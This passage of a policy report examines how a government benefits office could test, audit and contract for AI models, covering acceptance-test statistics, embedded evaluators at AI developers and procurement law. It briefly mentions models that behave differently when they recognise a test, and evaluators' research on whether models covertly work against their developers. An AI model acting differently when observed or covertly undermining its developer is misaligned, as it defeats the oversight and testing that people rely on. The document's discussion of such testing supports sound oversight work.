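Sellers object that auditors might leak a model or the methods behind it. Casper and colleagues reply that an auditor can run tests through an interface that never releases the weights, or work in a secure room on the developer's premises, as nuclear inspectors do. Contracts can require auditors to keep information confidential, as they do for financial auditors. The researchers add that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because competitors recruit them. They admit that nobody has designed an interface that is both flexible enough for a thorough audit and fully secure. Some internal measurements would let an outsider reconstruct the weights.

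The security objection has some basis. METR (2026), the nonprofit evaluator, disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses. It sorts its documents and messages into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see what that model writes. A benefits office would find it hard to match these precautions, which is a good reason not to ask for a model's weights.

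### The interface a buyer needs

The office needs to run hundreds of cases automatically on the system its caseworkers use, with the same settings. Testing the underlying model alone is not enough. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said the software around a model can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. She also said that testing a complete agent is still expensive.

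The office has to label test applications so that they don't trigger real payments. The label should be in the payment system, where the model can't read it, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) lists this problem, known as evaluation awareness, among the limits of testing finished models.

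The assistant's version must also stay fixed during the test. Fixing the model is not enough, because the seller can also change the assistant's behaviour by editing its instructions, filters, tools or reference documents. The contract should give each combination of these parts a version number and require notice before any part changes. When a change is due, the office needs access to both versions so it can run the same cases through each. GSA's clause guarantees only part of this, since it mostly requires only best or reasonable efforts from sellers.

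### An acceptance test with 300 cases

Suppose the office draws 300 past applications at random, removes the names, and has experienced caseworkers agree on the correct pile for each. The assistant sorts all 300 correctly. If its true failure rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

If the assistant's failure rate were p = 1%, the chance of a perfect score would be 4.9%. The office can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For a test with no failures, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.

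If one case fails, the limit rises to about 1.6%. A rule that allows no failures also rejects many good systems, as the last column of the table shows. An assistant with a 1% failure rate has at most a 5% chance of passing any one of these tests.

| Cases | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 4.9% | 55% |
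| 473 | 1 | 5.0% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 2.9% | 95% |

The larger test costs more but is much fairer to a good seller, who would otherwise have a nearly 50% chance of losing the contract through bad luck.

The independence of the test cases matters as much as their number. If the office writes 10 template applications and makes 30 copies of each with different names, an assistant that mishandles one template may fail all 30 copies. In the worst case, the office has only 10 independent results, and if all 10 are successes, it can conclude only that the failure rate is below 26%. The result also applies only to applications like those in the sample. If 30 of the 300 contain scanned documents and the assistant handles all 30 correctly, its failure rate on scans could still be as high as 9.5%.

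A 1% error limit may still be too high, because an office that handles 100,000 applications a year could missort up to 1,000 of them.

### When the seller changes the model

The calculation holds only if the failure rate stays the same during and after the test. Like a certificate for an encryption module, the test covers only one version, so when the seller replaces the model, the 300 old results put no limit on the new version's failure rate.

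Suppose the office runs 1,000 fresh cases through both versions, and they give different answers on 12. The new version is wrong on 10 of these and the old version on 2. If both versions were equally likely to be wrong when their answers differ, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so the new version is probably worse. This comparison needs fewer cases than two separate tests because cases that are hard for both versions cancel out. The office should also run the old version twice to see how often its answers change.

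Without access to the old version, the office would know only how many times the new one failed. It could compare that number with last year's, but the applications may have become harder since then.

### When the seller knows the test

A seller that has the 300 test cases can correct the assistant's answers to them and change nothing else. An assistant that fails 10% of the time would then always get a perfect score on those cases, though it would have practically no chance of one on 300 unseen cases. Casper and colleagues give this as one reason that testing a model with queries can mislead, because developers who know the test can change the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw.

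OMB says the seller should not have access to an agency's test data. That is difficult when the seller hosts the assistant, because the office has to send test applications to the seller's system. The office can still keep the correct answers to itself and prohibit the seller from storing test cases or training on them. It can also build a pool of several thousand cases and draw new ones for each test. If the office reports a failed case to the seller for repair, it should remove that case from the pool, because a correct answer after the repair is weak evidence of how the assistant handles other cases.

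### GSA's work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Few offices could build such a pool alone, so a shared testing service would help. On 18 March 2026 GSA signed an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that measures the abilities and security of leading AI models, to support USAi, GSA's platform where agencies try out AI tools. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) promises guidelines for assessing systems before deployment and tools for measuring their performance afterwards, but gives no date for either. According to MeriTalk, the Center will choose benchmarks, interpret the results and do hands-on testing. GSA says it wants to make testing clearer and more consistent before agencies use AI systems.

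*GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that more than 25 agencies were using USAi by June and that GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year. A shared testing method could save each agency from developing its own and let agencies compare results. But a general benchmark would not include the benefits office's forms or rules, so the office would still have to write its own test cases.

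### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

A few outside groups now have much deeper access than any buyer has, under voluntary agreements with the developers. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced employee-like access for a METR team. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table covers the three arrangements with the fullest published terms.

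| Evaluator | Team and length | Scope | Redaction and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic can't veto findings, but can require redactions in set categories and decides what falls within them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
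| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December | A handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

At OpenAI, METR will also search the company's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour) for misconduct that existing tests may have missed. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the programme but says it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

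Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce's access is not "employee-like". Its staff can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise treats the right to publicly explain its limits as essential.

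Interviews are more restricted. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complained to NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. In September, it had also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

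Giving auditors access inside a company doesn't guarantee that outsiders will see the evidence, and redaction has already limited what the public can check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose which important evidence was missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, said the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted.

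The benefits office has shallower access than these evaluators but a firmer right to it. It chooses its own tests, needs nobody's approval for its staff, and can end the contract if the seller refuses. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. That is a fair objection to treating METR as a regulator, but evaluators can still find problems the company missed.

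The two kinds of audit also cover different problems. The embedded teams mostly study whether powerful models might escape control or deceive their developers. They will not discover that an assistant treats an unreadable tenancy agreement as missing. But Apollo Research argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the events behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A buyer could run its own tests of the product and ask the seller for any embedded assessment of the underlying model, with a list of what the developer redacted.

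### Who would do the auditing, and at what cost

If a caseworker takes 25 minutes to write and check one case, a 300-case test takes 125 hours, and four such tests a year take 500 hours. Four 1,000-case tests take almost 1,700 hours, roughly one full-time job. The computing cost is small by comparison. A large benefits agency has the staff for this, but a small office with one AI subscription probably doesn't and would have to rely on GSA or on another agency's results.

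Deeper audits need specialists who are harder to find. METR's assessment at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At an assumed $300,000 a year for each specialist, this labour, about half a person-year, would cost about $160,000, which is less than many software contracts but far too much to repeat for every product an agency buys.

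METR did not charge Anthropic. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says it accepts no compensation for such work, although companies give it access and free use of their models. It depends on donors, and METR (2025) estimated that each of its main lines of work, including risk assessment, could use about $5 million in 2026. Donors are unlikely to pay for routine checks of benefits software. Paid auditors could do that work, preferably with the agency as their client, since an auditor chosen and paid by the seller has a reason to be lenient. California's planned list of certified assessors might eventually supply some. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could fund embedded evaluators and protect their access and independence.

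It is doubtful that agencies have the capacity to test AI systems themselves. There is no known count of federal employees who can do this work, but agencies still test very little of their software against accessibility rules, and AI tests are harder to design and go out of date sooner. An agency that can't staff regular testing would do better to require one modest test before acceptance and another before each model change than to buy an annual audit right that nobody uses.

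## How far buying power and the law let a government push AI companies

An agency with the staff to test an AI system still needs a seller that will accept the test. The US government's buying power gives it limited ability to insist, because the leading AI companies earn nearly all their revenue from other customers. The government can also punish a company that refuses its terms, as it did to Anthropic in 2026, but the law restricts what it may demand and how it may retaliate.

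### The government's share of revenue

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is about $67 billion at a yearly rate. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* summarises what the company told a court in its dispute with the Defense Department. The head of its public-sector business expected an immediate loss of more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue, and the company projected that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from Defense Department work might be at risk.

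GSA's figures suggest a rough ceiling on the government's buying power. GSA claims that its OneGov programme, which negotiates discounts for the whole government, has saved $1.4 billion on AI tools for about 3.5 million federal employees (quoted in Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). GSA calculated this against list prices, and agencies paid almost nothing, so the savings roughly equal the list price of the tools they received, about $400 per employee.

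| Measure of government business | Amount | Share of $67 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's expected immediate loss of yearly revenue | More than $150 million | 0.2% |
| Ceiling of the Defense Department's 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | $200 million each | 0.3% |
| "Hundreds of millions" in defence revenue, taken as $500 million | $500 million | 0.7% |
| One company supplying all 3.5 million employees at list price | $1.4 billion | 2.1% |

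The last row assumes that the savings cover a single year and that one company served every federal employee. It leaves out state governments and could be too low if agencies start using agents heavily, since an agent can use far more computing than a chat subscription. The government's share was higher when the executives made their estimates earlier in the year, because Anthropic was smaller and its revenue then grew 45% in the third quarter alone.

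At these shares, a company in the three-choice model would build a government-only version. Suppose a company with $67 billion in revenue faces the same illustrative costs as before, including a log that costs 0.1% of revenue to run. One product for everyone would cost $87 million in the first year, and a government-only version about $35 million. Sales of $150 million to the government would earn $75 million in profit, so the company would build the log, but only for the government. Raising the government's share to 2% would not change that choice.

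The $10 billion company in the earlier example would sell one product, with the log, to all its customers if the log's net running cost stayed below about 0.15% of private revenue. For the $67 billion company, the limit is about 0.02%, because it has more private accounts to equip while a second version costs the same. A second version might cost a larger company more, which would raise the limit. But OpenAI and Google already have government offerings, and FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026) describes Anthropic's separate platform. Adding a log to an existing government edition may cost much less than $15 million a year, which would lower the limit.

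Private customers could still get the log if they want it. The six-month log priced earlier cost 0.08% of what the agency paid for its assistant, so customers would need to value it at only about 60 cents for every $1,000 they spend.

The government has more financial leverage over xAI because xAI belongs to SpaceX. US agencies supplied one-fifth of SpaceX's 2025 revenue of roughly $18.7 billion, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). Much of that paid for rockets and satellites. By comparison, Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reports that the AI unit, which includes the social network X, took in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026. SpaceX might accept an unprofitable condition on its AI models to please the government, which buys its launches.

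### Bargaining at a dollar per agency

In August 2025, OpenAI offered ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 each and Google offered Gemini for $0.47, according to Token Runner's *A Dollar a Year* (2026). Anthropic also charged $1 for Claude, though accounts differ on whether that was per agency or per user.

If 100 agencies had accepted Google's offer, they would have paid $47 in total. At that price, losing the government's business would cost the seller almost no revenue and may save it computing costs. The companies presumably wanted millions of government workers to get used to their products, so that agencies would pay more later. GSA's bargaining power was therefore greatest before the first deals, when few workers depended on any of these products.

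The health department's experience shows how a government's buying power can fade. The department gave Claude to all its workers in December 2025, according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026). Bruce (2026) reports in *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic* that, as the $1 deal for Claude neared its end in October 2026, the department planned to buy Claude without competition to keep it running. The department would have trouble demanding a new audit hook in that purchase, and would have a better opportunity in the broader competition it plans.

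GSA is now replacing the promotional prices with discounts on usage. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reported the first of these agreements in September. Under it, OpenAI gives governments 50% off. The agreement's provisions include GSA's AI terms and conditions and a duty to give GSA data on usage and savings, according to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic's new deal offers federal agencies 40% off, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). Google has extended its $0.47 offer to 28 February 2027.

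The OpenAI and Anthropic deals require no minimum purchase. This lets agencies leave easily, but the companies have no guaranteed sales to justify investing in a feature. GSA could instead give up part of its discount. If agencies used $100 million of a company's services a year at list price, accepting 40% off rather than 50% would give the company another $10 million a year, enough to pay for a log that costs $20 million over two years.

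When sellers charge by use, the agency pays for every token in a long explanation. Charging by use also makes logs more useful. FedScoop cites a complaint by the analyst firm Gartner that sellers do not make clear how they calculate and bill token use. A log with token counts would help the benefits office check its invoices, and private customers who pay by use have the same reason to want one.

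### Pressure beyond the government's own spending

A company in a dispute with the government can lose far more than the government's own business. Anthropic told the court that it could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and others that depend on the Defense Department. It has also warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases or demand extra contractual protections (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Government approval may also reassure private customers, such as a cautious bank, but there is no good estimate of how many sales it brings.

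Resellers make the government's share of AI companies' sales harder to measure. Agencies can buy OpenAI's models through resellers and cloud marketplaces, so an AI company's accounts may record a sale to a cloud provider when the final user is a benefits office.

Allied governments could increase the pressure by asking for the same features. If together they supplied 5% of the $67 billion company's revenue, it would lose about $1.7 billion of profit by refusing to sell to them, and would be very unlikely to do so to avoid providing a $35 million log. But it could still sell all of them the same government-only version. The alliance would benefit private customers more if it produced a common log format that other software could read.

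Companies may also accept purchase terms because they need good relations with the government as a regulator. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled them for every customer to make sure it complied, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The restrictions affected private customers faster than most purchase conditions have. The department later lifted the restrictions.

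### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses of Claude, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on a court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 27 February to accept, and that Anthropic refused on 26 February.

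That month, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. The same day, GSA published its first draft AI clause, which included a similar "any lawful" licence.

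Anthropic challenged the department's action in two courts because the department had used two laws. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" and violated the company's free-speech rights, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority found ample support for the department's conclusion that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk covered by a 2018 law on supply-chain security.

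On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued, among other things, that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch.

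Anthropic refused the department's term even though refusing put far more money at risk than the government was paying it. The three-choice model would not predict this, because the term would have cost little to implement. Anthropic objected to what the government might do with the product. Sellers have less reason to object on principle to a log or a test interface, so the dispute is weak evidence that they would refuse to provide one.

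The Anthropic case is stronger evidence that a government can punish a refusal through other companies. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports lawyers' advice that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. If the September ruling stands, a department might argue that a model it can't inspect is also a security risk. That would be a powerful way to get audit access, but it would depend on one secretary's judgement rather than a published standard.

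The punishment was also inconsistent, and one agency's threat to exclude a product is weaker when another agency needs it. Eight months after Trump told agencies to stop using Claude, GSA signed an expanded agreement for it and the health department wanted to buy it without competition.

The ruling could also make the bargaining less visible. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests contractors may become more careful about publicising disputes with the department. Outsiders would then find it harder to learn which monitoring terms sellers had resisted, and why.

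### The link to economy and efficiency

Presidents usually base government-wide purchasing orders on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which lets them set policies for an "economical and efficient" purchasing system. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld President Carter's order that contractors follow wage and price guidelines. The court found the order closely enough linked to economy and efficiency because lower wages and prices would reduce the government's own costs.

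President Biden tested the limits of that link in September 2021 by requiring COVID-19 vaccination for many contractors' employees. His administration argued that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days, so contractors would work more efficiently. Three federal appeals courts, the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits, kept the requirement blocked for the parties before them. The Fifth Circuit worried that the same reasoning would let a president require contractors' workers to lose weight. A panel of the Ninth Circuit upheld the mandate, but Biden revoked it in May 2023 and the court later vacated the panel's decision. The Supreme Court never settled the question.

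Logs of the benefits office's own assistant are much more closely tied to economy in purchasing than a worker's vaccination is, because they help the office find wrongful refusals, reject defective work and check usage-based bills. A rule that contractors must also give logs to their private customers would be harder to defend. The government could argue that wider use would eventually make logs cheaper, but that benefit is about as indirect as the benefit of vaccinated workers taking fewer sick days.

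### States as buyers and as regulators

A US state has to show that it is acting as a buyer when its purchase conditions touch on matters that federal law controls. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down Wisconsin's policy of refusing to buy from companies that had broken federal labour law three times within five years. The justices saw the policy as an additional punishment for labour violations, which only federal law could impose, and it had little to do with the quality of what Wisconsin bought.

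Seven years later, in the *Boston Harbor* case, the Court unanimously allowed a Massachusetts agency to require contractors on its harbour cleanup to accept an agreement with construction unions in which the unions promised not to strike. The agency wanted this one project finished without interruption, as a private owner might.

A state that requires logs in its own Medicaid software resembles the Massachusetts agency, while one that refuses to buy from an AI company because the company's chatbot broke a federal consumer rule would be more like Wisconsin. California's planned certifications fall between the two, because they may cover a company's general safeguards as well as the product the state is buying.

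Both cases concerned federal labour law, but the risk for AI conditions depends on federal AI law. In December 2025, President Trump ordered his advisers to draft legislation that would override some state AI laws but exempt those on states' own AI purchases. Under such a statute, states could probably still set conditions on the AI they buy.

### Free speech

The First Amendment limits how a government can treat its contractors. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a rubbish hauler said a Kansas county had ended his contract because he criticised its commissioners. The Supreme Court held that contractors have some protection against such retaliation, though courts must weigh the contractor's interest in free speech against the government's interests as a buyer.

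The Court also restricts conditions that reach beyond the work the government pays for. In 2013 it struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV adopt a policy opposing prostitution. It held that Congress could choose what to fund but could not use the money to dictate the groups' views outside the funded program.

The benefits office can therefore specify the tone and accuracy of the answers it buys, much as it can edit a leaflet it pays a printer to produce. Refusing to buy from a company because its public chatbot expressed opinions the government dislikes would be harder to defend in court, although the law is unsettled on how far a model's output counts as its developer's speech. Requiring a factual log of database queries carries much less legal risk.

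### The European rule

EU purchasing law requires conditions to be linked to the subject of the contract. In 2002, the EU's Court of Justice allowed Helsinki to award points for lower noise and emissions in a bus tender. A year later, it rejected the part of an Austrian electricity tender that rewarded suppliers for renewable power beyond what the government would buy, because the extra power would have gone to other customers. A European benefits office would face the same problem if it required an AI company to provide an activity log for private hospitals.

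The Austrian judgment also limits what a buyer may score. The court held that an authority treats bidders unfairly if it uses a criterion that it neither intends nor is able to verify. Points for "faithful explanation" could fail this test unless the buyer specifies something measurable, such as how often planted notes affect a model's outputs without its explanations mentioning them.

The current EU procurement directive, from 2014, lets contract conditions cover how a product is made. A European government office could therefore ask how the seller trained the model, but could not require the seller to follow a general corporate policy. The predictions below apply these rules to three possible conditions.

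| Condition | US federal agency | US state | EU public body |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant keeps a log for the benefits office | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| The seller gives every customer a log | Weak link to economy | Looks like regulation | No link to the contract |
| The seller's public chatbot avoids certain opinions | Serious free-speech problem | Same | No link to the contract |

It would be legally safer for the office to try to reach private customers by requiring the log in the ordinary commercial edition, because it would be specifying only what it buys.

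### Objections to using the lever

An administration that can use contracts to demand logs can also use them to demand political content, as President Trump did in his order on "woke AI". He did not need logs or audit hooks to issue that order, so giving up those features would not prevent another one. An agency could make it harder for officials to misuse a test interface for political ends by putting its monitoring terms in a separate clause, limiting tests to the product's stated purpose, and publishing test questions after retiring them.

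Companies also have less reason to invest in meeting a condition that a new administration can reverse. The best remedy is a statute, like the one that requires federal agencies to buy Energy Star products, but a long contract can also help. OpenAI's OneGov agreement lasts until 31 December 2028, three weeks before the next presidential term begins. Any logging duties in it could outlast OMB's memorandum on unbiased AI, although the government could waive them or stop using the product.

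Small companies have good reason to worry about fixed costs, since a company with $5 million in revenue can't spend $20 million on a log. It could build a simpler one or buy a logging component, and an agency could require detailed records only for decisions that seriously affect people. Near-free offers from large companies may be a bigger barrier, because a start-up can't sell its product for $0.47. GSA signed its first direct OneGov contract with a small business in October 2026, more than a year after the first large AI deals (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*).

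The objection about democracy is harder to answer. Officials can write a contract clause without a vote in Congress, and a clause that changes products for everyone works much like legislation. Federal law generally requires public notice and comment before a purchasing policy that significantly affects contractors takes effect, and GSA changed its AI clause after hearing from sellers. But hospital patients and bank customers are less likely than sellers to comment on a purchasing notice. An agency doesn't need the consent of patients and customers to keep records of its own decisions. If its main purpose is to give them the same records, it should ask a legislature to require that.
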